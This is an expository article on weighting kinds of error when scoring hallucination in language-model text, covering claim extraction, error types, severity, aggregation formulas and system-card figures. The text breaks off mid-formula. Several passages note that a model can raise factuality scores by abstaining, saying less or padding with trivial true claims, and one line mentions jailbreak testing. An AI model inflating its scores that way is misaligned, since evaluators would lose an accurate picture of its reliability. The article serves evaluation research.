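# Weighting different kinds of error when scoring hallucination in generated text

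## What must be settled before errors in a generated text can be added up?

Hallucination usually means false or unsupported statements in text that a language model generates. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting likely continuations, and it can produce a wrong date or a nonexistent court case as fluently as a correct answer. Researchers and developers measure how often this happens to compare models, to decide whether one is fit for a task such as writing clinical notes, and to train models to make fewer errors. Most of these measurements produce a single number. But a text can contain several kinds of error at once, and combining them into one number requires deciding, explicitly or by default, how much a wrong dose counts relative to a wrong middle name, or invented information relative to missing information.

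Scoring usually takes five steps. An evaluator splits the text into claims, each a single checkable statement, and chooses a reference, which is the source, record or body of knowledge to judge them against. The evaluator then labels each claim by comparing it with the reference, gives each kind of error a weight (the number that multiplies it in the total), and combines the results. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and many later measures build on, is a simple example. It splits a model-written biography into short facts, compares each with Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. It assigns no explicit weights, so every fact counts equally.

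### Labelling a claim

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give a formal account of the labelling step. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the model's output and $C(y)$ for the set of claims in that output. The evaluator specifies a reference world model $W$, which can be a single document, a database or the current state of a web page, and a conflict policy $P$, a rule for which source wins when sources disagree. Together they fix a truth function for every claim $c$:

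$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in $C(y)$ is false, even if the model had no access to the reference. For example, a model's answer from memory about a Nobel Prize is false if the official record contradicts it.

Their worked example is a made-up news article about a company, TechCorp. In the article, quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply-chain disruption, and the shares fell 8%. In the model's summary, TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised a strong performance. The article is the reference, and under the conflict policy nothing overrides it. The revenue figure is therefore true, but the claims that TechCorp beat expectations and that Smith praised its performance are false,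 so the summary counts as a hallucination.

That verdict is a yes or a no. A summary with one false claim in fifty gets the same verdict as a summary with fifty false claims, so the definition cannot rank texts by itself. It is useful here because it makes explicit what an evaluator must decide before counting errors. One such decision is which reference to check the text against. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document supplied to the model dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. The answer is an error if the reference is the document, but not if it is the historical record.

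Evaluators must also choose how to extract claims from the text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues leave the method to whoever designs the evaluation, but ask that it preserve hedges, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. A program that drops "likely" can turn a cautious sentence into a false claim.

### Kinds of error

Two of the three labels correspond to the basic error types. A contradicted claim is one that the reference shows to be false, such as the claim that TechCorp beat expectations. An unsupported claim is one that the reference neither confirms nor refutes, as would have been the case if the summary had added that Smith took over as chief executive in 2019. Liu, Gangal and colleagues do not count such unknown claims as hallucinations, but other evaluators do. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a system for checking facts in long texts, groups claims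 that the evidence contradicts and claims on which the evidence is neutral under one heading.

Invented sources and entities often get their own category. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists fabricated entities alongside incorrect facts, and the seven-part scheme for medical answers in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes fabricated citations. Whether an invention is labeled false or unknown depends on how complete the reference is. In another example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a software agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only a confirm button and a cancel button. The page's code lists every button, so the claim that a Submit button exists is false. If a search fails to find a journal article, the article may be invented or the search may have missed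 it, so the cautious label is unknown. An evaluator who weights contradicted claims more heavily than unsupported ones will therefore penalize a made-up citation more or less heavily depending on the quality of the search.

An omission is something the text should have said but did not. The TechCorp summary leaves out the fall in the share price. Checking the claims in $C(y)$ cannot reveal this, because none of them corresponds to the missing information. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in FActScore and in their own measure in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. To count omissions, an evaluator needs a second list of what the text ought to contain, and making that list requires a judgement about what matters. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, missing information counts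 as an omission only if it was "necessary for safe and effective patient care".

Omission rates also have a different denominator from hallucination rates. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 clinical notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%). Omissions outnumber hallucinations nine to one by count, but only a little over two to one by rate. Anyone adding the two has to choose between counts and rates first, and the choice changes the ratio of omissions to hallucinations about fourfold.

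Older work divides hallucinations differently, into intrinsic and extrinsic. Under the definitions that a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues made standard, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from the source, though it may be true. In Cossio's example of an intrinsic error, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says the agency rejected it. These two categories match contradicted and unsupported when the source text is the reference. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, keeps "intrinsic" for inconsistency with the input but redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. An extrinsic hallucination in the older sense can be a correct and harmless addition, while in the newer sense it is a failure of knowledge, so a weight chosen for one cannot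 simply be applied to the other. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cautions that comparing results across benchmarks partly compares their definitions.

### Type, severity and importance

Error type is what went wrong. Severity is how bad an error is, judged on a scale such as minor, major and critical. Importance is how much a claim, true or false, matters to the question asked. Papers often conflate these, but a single sentence can show how they differ. Suppose someone asks what medicine a patient took home from hospital, and a model answers, "The patient, a retired nurse with no known allergies, went home on doxycycline tablets." According to the record, she is a retired teacher, is allergic to penicillin, and went home on doxycycline capsules.

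All three errors are contradictions. The wrong occupation is minor and has nothing to do with the question. The false statement about allergies is critical, because the next doctor may prescribe penicillin, but it matters little to the question, which was not about allergies. The mistake about the tablets is harmless, although it is in the very claim the question was about. If the record had not mentioned allergies, the claim about them would be unsupported instead of contradicted, and the danger to an allergic patient would be the same.

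Some research groups keep type and severity separate. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators give each error a category and, independently, a severity. Odd spacing around a punctuation mark and a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma" are both punctuation errors, but the first is minor and the second is major. The researchers left out a critical grade because they thought the line between major and critical would be highly subjective.

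Asgari and colleagues similarly separated type from severity. They sorted hallucinations into fabrications, negations, contextual errors and errors of causality, and graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They graded 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. An error's type is some guide to its severity but a poor substitute for it, because more than half of the hallucinations were minor and there were far more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

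*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest treatment of importance. A language model labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important to the user's query, with instructions to disregard whether the claim was correct. One illustration uses the question of how many planets the solar system has. It gives four flawed answers: one leaves out the number eight, one leaves out Venus, one gives the number as nine, and one mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. Together they cover every combination of type (missing or wrong) and importance (key or peripheral), yet the caption describes them as differing in "error type and severity". Importance is easy to mistake for severity here because an error in the key claim is usually the worst error in a quiz answer, though the allergy in the discharge note shows that this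 doesn't always hold elsewhere.

Even severity is an annotator's estimate from the text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes the usual taxonomies for relating the output to a reference and leaving out the reader. A hedged falsehood that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

### Weights that nobody assigned

By the time an evaluator sits down to choose weights, the earlier steps have already put some in place. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger pass a two-sentence text through three systems for splitting. The first sentence places France in Europe; the second gives its population as of 2026 as 64.5 million, without the overseas departments. VeriScore, an earlier fact-checking system, extracts two claims, one per sentence. RefChecker, another, extracts four short statements, and the population figure appears in three of them,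 because the statements about the year and about the overseas departments each repeat it. TriQua also arrives at four units but attaches the year and the exclusion to the population claim as qualifiers, so the figure appears once. Suppose that the population figure is wrong, or that only the year is. Simple counting then gives:

| Way of splitting | Units | Errors if the figure is wrong | Errors if the year is wrong |
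|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 4 | 3 (25% supported) | 1 (75% supported) |
| VeriScore | 2 | 1 (50% supported) | 1 (50% supported) |
| TriQua | 4 | 1 (75% supported) | 1 (75% supported) |

RefChecker's split counts one false population figure three times and a false year once, which gives populations three times the weight of dates even though nobody chose that weighting.

The evidence suggests that this distorts real scores less than the example implies. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues applied seven ways of splitting to the same biographies, 500 from each of twelve models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the spread in FActScore comes from one method, which relies on a grammatical parser and produced many claims (14%) that the original sentence did not support. Without it, the averages lie between 33.0%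 and 35.3%, and the methods with the fewest and the most claims both average 33.0%. Finer splitting hardly changes an average if true and false sentences split into similar numbers of claims. Comparisons between two models with similar scores are less reliable. Vicuna 7B scores above the larger Vicuna 13B under five of the seven methods and below it under the other two.

Duplicates are a more direct problem. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) inspected 50 sets of extracted claims and found 12 in which the extractor had split one fact into redundant parts, for instance by stating twice that metformin reduces the liver's production of glucose. The paper considers this harmless to answer-level measures because both parts can still be checked. That seems right for a yes-or-no verdict but not for a percentage, because a duplicated true claim raises the score and a duplicated false one lowers it. *Core* (2024)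 points out that a model can raise its factual precision by repeating what is most likely true or by padding the text with trivial claims.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger count repeated units once, and found that their scores then agreed better with human judgements. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of document-reading systems, groups some errors that share a cause, such as a whole table in the wrong decimal convention. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which scores simulated patients in mental-health interviews, counts only the most severe error per item in each turn of the conversation. Counting rules like these also set weights. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a claim fails if any of its two to four component facts fails, so one failed fact weighs as much as four. Freitag and colleagues capped the errors in a segment at five, which gives a sixth error a weight of zero.

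The treatment of "unknown" claims can change the total more than any of this. For example, a text might have ten claims, of which six are true, one is false and three are unknown. If only false claims count as errors, the error rate is 10%. If unknown claims also count, it is 40%, and an unverifiable claim weighs as much as a contradicted one. If the evaluator drops the unknown claims, one of the remaining seven is false and the rate is 14%.

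Freitag and colleagues argue that any scoring of translations rests implicitly on an identification of errors, and that annotators should therefore record the errors first and derive scores from the record afterwards, according to what a given use requires. The same order of work suits hallucination. Once the claims, the reference and the labels are in place, a score takes the general form

$$S = f(w_1, \dots, w_k;\; n_1, \dots, n_k;\; L)$$

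where $n_i$ is the number of errors of kind $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that kind, and $L$ is the length of the text in words or claims, which some scores ignore. A "kind" can be an error type, a grade of severity, a level of importance or a combination of these; *LQM* (2026), a scheme for translation, weights every type equally and lets only severity vary. An evaluator still has to say which function $f$ to use, which weights to put into it, and on what grounds anyone should accept them.

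## How are labels on single claims combined into one score?

Two evaluators can agree on every label and every grade of severity and still rank two responses in opposite orders if they combine the labels by different rules. Suppose two models explain how an adult should take the painkiller paracetamol, and each response contains ten claims. Response A has one error, giving the maximum daily dose as 8 grams instead of 4. Response B gives the correct dose but has three trivial errors, about the year the drug went on sale, the chemist who first made it and the shape of the tablets. Most people would rather have B, but A scores higher under several common rules.

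### Counting every error equally

The bluntest rule scores a response 1 if it contains at least one error and 0 if it contains none, so A and B tie at 1. The average over many responses is the share that contain an error, which is easy to explain. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of AI tools on questions about a set of documents, 12 of 40 responses contained a hallucination: 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. Those figures don't show how many errors each flawed response contained or how serious they were. The researchers graded severity separately and called five of the hallucinations, or 14%, alarming, which implies roughly 36 hallucinations in all, or about three per flawed response.

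The share of flawed responses also rises with length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, a response with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with fifty claims has a 64% chance. A similar pattern appears in *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, whose answers averaged more than 20 words, tended to have more partial hallucinations than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, whose answers averaged fewer than eight.

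Mistakes by the checker accumulate in the same way. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will flag 40% of flawless ten-claim responses. Automatic checkers have had much larger error rates. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which the best checker scored only 0.63 at identifying false claims. This score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims the checker caught.

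Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, illustrate what all-or-nothing scoring loses with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10.0%. Earlier methods would have given both a zero. For a response $y$ with a set of short facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, their own score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

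Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Response A, which contains the dangerous dose, scores 0.9, while B scores only 0.7. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps the equal weighting, which is easier to accept for biographies than for instructions about medicines.

Counting irrelevant facts the same as unsupported ones affects even Min and colleagues' own results. Human annotators labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%, a figure that can be reproduced only by keeping irrelevant facts in the denominator, where they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. Without them, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85% and ChatGPT about 65% instead of 58.3%, widening the gap between the two systems from 13 points to 21.

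Abstentions, by contrast, don't count, because a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over only the prompts it answers. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and would have scored 50.0% if each refusal had counted as zero. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by declining often or by writing fewer facts. They also found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, so stopping early would also raise the score.

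Averaging over responses also gives more weight to errors in responses with fewer claims. Wang and colleagues say the usual way to score a model is to compute the percentage of true claims in each response, then average the percentages. If one response has two claims and another has 48, an error in the short response lowers the average by 25 points, while an error in the long one lowers it by about one point. Pooling all 50 claims would count the two errors equally.

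### Adding a target for how much to say

To stop models from scoring well by saying little, Wei and colleagues introduced a measure called F1 at K in 2024, along with a fact-checking system, SAFE, and a set of prompts, LongFact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it. Let $s$ be the number of supported claims in a response, $L$ the total number of claims and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full marks for completeness. Then

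$$P = \frac{s}{L}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{s}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if $s = 0$. $P$ is precision, the same share of supported claims as before. $R_K$ stands in for recall, which would normally require a list of everything the response ought to contain. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in all the models' responses for a given kind of task. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula.

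If $K = 10$, response A scores 0.9 and response B 0.7, the same as with precision alone. If $K = 7$, both responses reach full recall and their scores rise to 0.95 and 0.82, but A stays ahead. The target penalizes short answers regardless of what they omit, so leaving out the maximum dose has the same effect on recall as leaving out a description of the tablets. The problem is smaller when the prompt lists the claims that the response should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets $K$ to the number of claims on that list.

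Good recall can also make up for poor precision. A worked example in *FactReasoner* (2025) has a precision of 0.43 and an F1 at K of 0.57 with $K = 7$. Those numbers fit a response with six supported claims out of fourteen. More than half of its claims lack support, but six is close to the target of seven, which raises the score above one half.

This measure mostly penalizes claims that nobody has shown to be false. When annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into one unsupported category. Anyone who wanted to weight contradictions more heavily would first have to separate them again.

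### Giving errors different weights

A weighted sum is the most direct way to make a wrong dose count for more than a wrong tablet shape. With $n_i$ errors of kind $i$, each of weight $w_i$, the penalty is

$$E = \sum_i w_i n_i$$

and a lower number is better. Give each trivial error a weight of 1 and the dose error a weight of $w$. A's penalty is then $w$ and B's is 3, so B wins as soon as the dose error counts more than three times as much as a trivial one. With $w = 10$, the penalties are 10 and 3. Professional translation scoring works in much the same way, with fixed points for minor and major errors.

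Such a sum can give a very different picture from a count of flawed answers, as in *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants on 15 questions. It deducts more for hallucinated information about a project or library than for missing information. o3 was one of the best models overall, although 10 of its 15 answers contained a hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 hallucinated in only seven answers each but scored lower overall, mostly because they left out more information, even though omissions carried a smaller deduction. Fifteen questions are weak evidence of which model is better, but the results show that the choice of which omissions to count can matter as much as the weights.

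Evaluators can modify the sum in several ways. Dividing it by the number of claims, or by the number of words, gives a weighted error rate:

$$E_{\text{rate}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i n_i}{L}$$

This gives A 1.0 and B 0.3. Capping the sum at a limit $M$, so that the penalty is $\min(E, M)$, stops one disastrous response from dominating a model's average. With a limit of 5, A's penalty falls from 10 to 5 and B's stays at 3, but with a limit of 3 the two responses tie. A cap can therefore cancel the effect of the weights. The most severe option is to keep only the worst error, $\max_i w_i$ over the errors present, which gives A 10 and B 1.

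Multiplication offers another way to combine scores. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, proposes a composite that is also called HalluScore but has nothing to do with the question-answering benchmark of that name. It is a weighted geometric mean, in which each component is raised to a power and the results are multiplied:

$$\text{HalluScore} = (1 - \epsilon_f)^{0.4} \cdot \sigma_s^{0.3} \cdot (1 - \phi)^{0.3}$$

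Here $\epsilon_f$ is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, and $\phi$ is the share that have no traceable source. The remaining component, $\sigma_s$, measures how similar in meaning the response's sentences are to one another. If both responses have a $\sigma_s$ of 0.8 and no untraceable claims, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.81.

The table below gives all the results, with a weight of 10 for the dose error where the rule uses weights.

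| Rule | Response A | Response B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Share of supported claims (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| F1 at K, with K = 10 (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Weighted sum (lower is better) | 10 | 3 | B |
| Weighted sum per claim (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.3 | B |
| Weighted sum capped at 5 (lower is better) | 5 | 3 | B |
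| Worst error only (lower is better) | 10 | 1 | B |
| HalluScan's composite (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.81 | A |

Cherif argues that a geometric mean prevents a high score on one component from masking a low score on another. This holds when a component's score is near zero, and if every claim is false, the whole score is zero. The effect is mild at higher scores. A response in which half the claims are false still gets 0.76 for its first factor, and the wrong dose lowers response A's score by only about 4%. The formula also doesn't distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong tablet shape, because its weights apply to components and not to individual errors.

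The reasons for the exponents are also unclear. Cherif describes them both as giving factual errors the most weight and as balancing the three components equally. To test the composite, Cherif split 600 responses from small models into a training set and a test set of 180, then compared the test set's scores with an automatic measure of quality based on known correct answers. The correlation was 0.103, so the composite accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality. Cherif reports this as statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but with 180 responses, a correlation of 0.103 gives a $p$ of about 0.17, so chance could easily explain it. Before Cherif reversed the direction of some component scores that had come out backwards, the correlation was −0.208.

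This composite did poorly, but the result is weak evidence against geometric means in general. Several of the automatic detectors in the study barely worked on these small models, and one performed slightly worse than chance, so no formula could have combined their labels into a good score.

### What a sound rule should do

A scoring rule should meet at least three conditions. Adding an error to a response should never improve its score. Padding a response with easy true claims should not hide a serious error. And a response should not score worse just because it is long.

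Averaging severity per error breaks the condition about added errors. Response A has a single error with a weight of 10, so its average is 10. If A also gets the shape of the tablets wrong, an error with a weight of 1, the average becomes $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$. The response now contains more false information, yet its average severity falls by almost half. A report that gives only this average could therefore show an improvement when a model starts making more small mistakes.

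Dividing a weighted sum by length can also lower the penalty when a response adds an error, because each new error is also a new claim. If a response makes five claims and its only error is a wrong dose with a weight of 10, its penalty is $10/5 = 2$ per claim. Adding a false claim about the tablets, with a weight of 1, lowers the penalty to $11/6 \approx 1.83$. This happens whenever the new error's weight is smaller than the average penalty per claim. It cannot happen when all errors have the same weight, because the average penalty then never exceeds that weight.

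HalluScan's composite has a similar flaw. If five of ten claims contradict the facts and none are untraceable, the two claim-based factors multiply to 0.758. Adding an eleventh claim that has no source raises this product to 0.763, and the composite rises too if sentence similarity stays constant. This happens because the share of contradicted claims falls from 5 in 10 to 5 in 11, which raises the product more than the small penalty for an untraceable claim lowers it.

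With capped sums, worst-error scores and the any-error rule, an extra error never improves a response's score, but often it doesn't worsen it either. Once a response has reached the cap, further errors don't change its score. Worst-error scoring gives the same score to a response that doubles the safe dose for adults and one that also doubles it for children.

Padding is a problem for every rule that divides by the response's own length. Adding 24 easy true claims to response A, such as that paracetamol is a medicine and that pharmacies sell it, raises its share of supported claims from 90% to 97%. Its weighted penalty per claim falls to $10/34 = 0.294$, slightly better than B's 0.3, even though A still gives the wrong dose. F1 at K doesn't prevent this, because precision keeps rising after recall stops rising at K.

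Claim extraction can itself pad a text with overlapping or trivial claims, much as duplicating claims does. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. SAFE also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number.

If error penalties are summed without dividing by length, padding a text with true claims can't lower its total, but longer texts tend to get higher totals. If two models make errors at the same rate and one writes answers twice as long, it will get about twice the penalty. One solution is to divide the sum by a length that the evaluator fixes for each prompt beforehand, such as the number of claims a complete answer needs. All responses to that prompt then have the same denominator, so neither padding with true claims nor adding an error can reduce the penalty, and totals from short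 and long tasks become comparable. A longer answer to the same prompt will still tend to collect more errors, which seems acceptable because its reader encounters all of them. This method also requires someone to decide how long a complete answer is.

| Rule | Can an extra error improve the score? | Can padding hide a grave error? | Do longer texts score worse at the same error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
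| Any error | No | No | Yes |
| Share of supported claims | No | Yes | No |
| F1 at K | No | Yes | No |
| Average severity per error | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted sum | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum per claim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capped sum | No | No | Yes, up to the cap |
| Worst error only | No | No | Yes |
| HalluScan's composite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum over a fixed length | No | No | Only within a prompt |

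### Whether small errors can outweigh a grave one

Even a rule that passes all these tests may be compensatory, meaning that good claims, or the absence of small errors, can offset a serious error. For example, under a plain weighted sum that gives a wrong dose a weight of 10 and a wrong detail about tablets or chemists a weight of 1, a text with one wrong dose scores better than a text with eleven wrong details. An evaluator may accept this for an encyclopedia article but reject it for a medicine leaflet.

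Under worst-error scoring, the rest of an answer can't make up for its worst error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests that accompanied the model's release, applies the same logic to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A model that faces $n$ attempts passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This suits a setting in which an attacker needs to succeed only once. It also suits medical answers if a single wrong dose is enough to cause harm, whatever else the answer contains.

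Worst-error scoring ignores every error less severe than the worst one. A better version compares the number of critical errors first, then uses major errors to break ties and minor errors to break any that remain. A weighted sum can produce the same ranking if the number of less severe errors is capped. For instance, if the evaluator counts at most 20 minor errors per response, each with a weight of 1, then giving a major error a weight of 21 ensures that minor errors cannot outweigh it.

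All these strict rules depend heavily on the severity labels. If an annotator wrongly grades one trivial error as critical, that label alone can determine which response scores higher. The same mistake doesn't change a score that only measures the share of supported claims. Strict scoring therefore makes most sense when someone can check every critical label a second time.

### Reporting severities without a total

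An evaluator can also leave the counts separate. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, had AI coding agents rebuild 51 published research papers from a short overview and the original figures, tables and references. A language model extracted the claims in each rebuilt paper and labelled each one as supported by the original, neutral or contradictory. It graded contradictions as major (such as a wrong number or an invented result) or minor (such as an exaggeration). A second model rechecked every contradiction against the original paper's files.

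Miyai and colleagues scored presentation separately from errors, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 3.86 for presentation and made 10.4 major errors per paper. Codex, running on GPT-5.4, scored 3.59 and made 3.0 major errors per paper. To combine the two measures into one score, the researchers would have had to decide whether 0.27 more points for presentation outweighed 7.4 more major errors per paper, and readers could not have recovered that trade-off from the total. The researchers checked 97 of the major errors by hand and found that 96% were genuine, but they did not measure how many the method had missed.

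Reporting the count for each label separately still weights the labels if some counts are left out. The protocol calls for counts of supported claims, neutral claims, major contradictions and minor contradictions, but the main results report only major contradictions, which in effect gives minor contradictions a weight of zero.

OpenAI combined a rate and a strict rule in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, a language model with web access identified minor and major errors in each response. OpenAI then reported the percentage of claims with an error of either grade, and the percentage of responses with at least one major error. On the paracetamol question, A does better on the percentage of claims and B on the percentage of responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, adds the number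 of correct claims per response:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking comes first on both error measures, so nobody has to choose between them to see that it made fewer errors than the others. For the two older models, the choice decides the order. o3 has a slightly lower rate of incorrect claims than GPT-4o but more responses with a major error. Its responses also contain more claims, which gives each one more chances to include a major error. The differences are small and may be noise. The last column guards against a different misreading: gpt-5-main made fewer errors than GPT-4o partly while saying less.

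OpenAI checked the grading model against human judgements and found 75% agreement on whether claims were factual. When OpenAI manually inspected disagreements, it mostly sided with the model. However, the percentage of responses with a major error also depends on the line between major and minor errors, which this check did not test.

According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI kept both measures in its later card for GPT-5.2, which had errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of responses. In the same comparison, GPT-5 Thinking reportedly had 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas its figures on the original card were 4.5% and 4.8%. The first measure fell by three quarters while the second rose by half, so the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed between cards. Such figures can therefore be compared only within a single card.

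Publishing the parts lets readers apply weights of their own and find the point at which a ranking changes. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in the GPT-5 card, is a good example. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* splits the results into three: gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $w$ points. gpt-5-thinking-mini then moves ahead once

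$$22 - 26w > 24 - 75w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{49} \approx 0.04$$

An evaluator who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, and doesn't need to settle the exact weight. The two paracetamol responses are harder to rank because their order changes at a weight of 3, so an evaluator needs some reason to think a wrong dose is at least three times as bad as a wrong tablet shape.

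## Why should some kinds of error count more than others?

The simplest reason to weight a wrong dose more heavily than a wrong tablet shape is that a wrong dose can hurt someone. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives the example of a program that summarizes a doctor's consultation with a patient. If the summary wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably won't change the patient's care. Reiter concludes that a system that makes more errors can be preferable if fewer of them do damage.

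Both errors are of the same type, invented symptoms, so a scheme that gave all inventions one weight would treat them alike. The example therefore supports weighting individual claims more than it supports weighting types. Type is still a rough guide to severity, as it was in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, and it can be used when nobody can grade every claim.

The consequences of an error depend on facts outside the sentence. If the patient came in with stomach pain, a report that the patient's wife was vomiting would suggest that both of them caught a virus or ate the same bad food, so a false report could change the diagnosis. Consequences also depend on whose interests the evaluator has in mind. Reiter mentions a tourism study that graded errors by their impact on the business. A false claim that a hotel has a pool may bring the hotel bookings but spoil the guest's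 holiday. The two vomiting errors are still not equally bad, but people can reasonably disagree about how much worse one is.

### Some claims answer the question

An error in the answer to the user's question can make the whole response useless, even if it harms nobody. Wanner and colleagues, who labelled claims as vital, okay or less important, tested how much such errors lower standard scores. They took 6,733 queries from six datasets. Some queries were open-ended, such as requests for a biography, and others had a single answer. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in response to each query. It then made two versions with as few changes as possible, one omitting the most important piece of information and the other falsifying it. For a query about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified version changed Apache to Sioux.

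To measure what was missing, GPT-4o also drew up a list of the information that a response to each query should contain, based on source documents, and labelled each item as vital or okay. The results for single-answer queries were as follows:

| Measure | Normal response | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
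| Supported claims, vital only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Expected information present | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Expected information present, vital only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Responses missing a vital item | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore drops by only six points when the answer is wrong and doesn't drop at all when the answer is missing. This is mostly because an average response contains about 22 claims, so one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 points. Only four or five of those claims are vital, so one false vital claim lowers the score by more than 20 points on the measure that counts only vital claims.

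The advantage is much smaller for open-ended queries. Falsifying the key information lowers FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8% and the share of vital claims that are supported from 82.7% to 75.4%. A biography has no single key fact, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per response as vital.

The design also favours the new measures, because GPT-4o both chose which information to alter and labelled the claims by importance. The experiment therefore shows that the measures catch errors in what GPT-4o rates as important, but no human readers were asked whether they agreed with those ratings. The measure that flags any unsupported vital claim also flags 45% of the unaltered responses, so either GPT-4o often got something vital wrong in those responses, or the labels and the fact-checking are unreliable.

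Counting only vital claims gives every other claim a weight of zero. In the earlier discharge note example, the false statement that the patient has no allergies wouldn't count, because the question was about her medicine. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but they consider this unrealistic because claims ranked next to each other are often equally important. They leave open where the weights should come from, and suggest that this may depend on the topic and on what users want.

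### Some errors lead to others

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, weight a claim by how well connected its subject is. They tested ten language models as research agents, which search the literature and reason through biomedical questions in several steps. They also built a graph in which each node is a concept, such as a protein or a disease, and each link is a relation reported in the literature. If the concept behind claim $c$ has $d_c$ links, the claim's weight is

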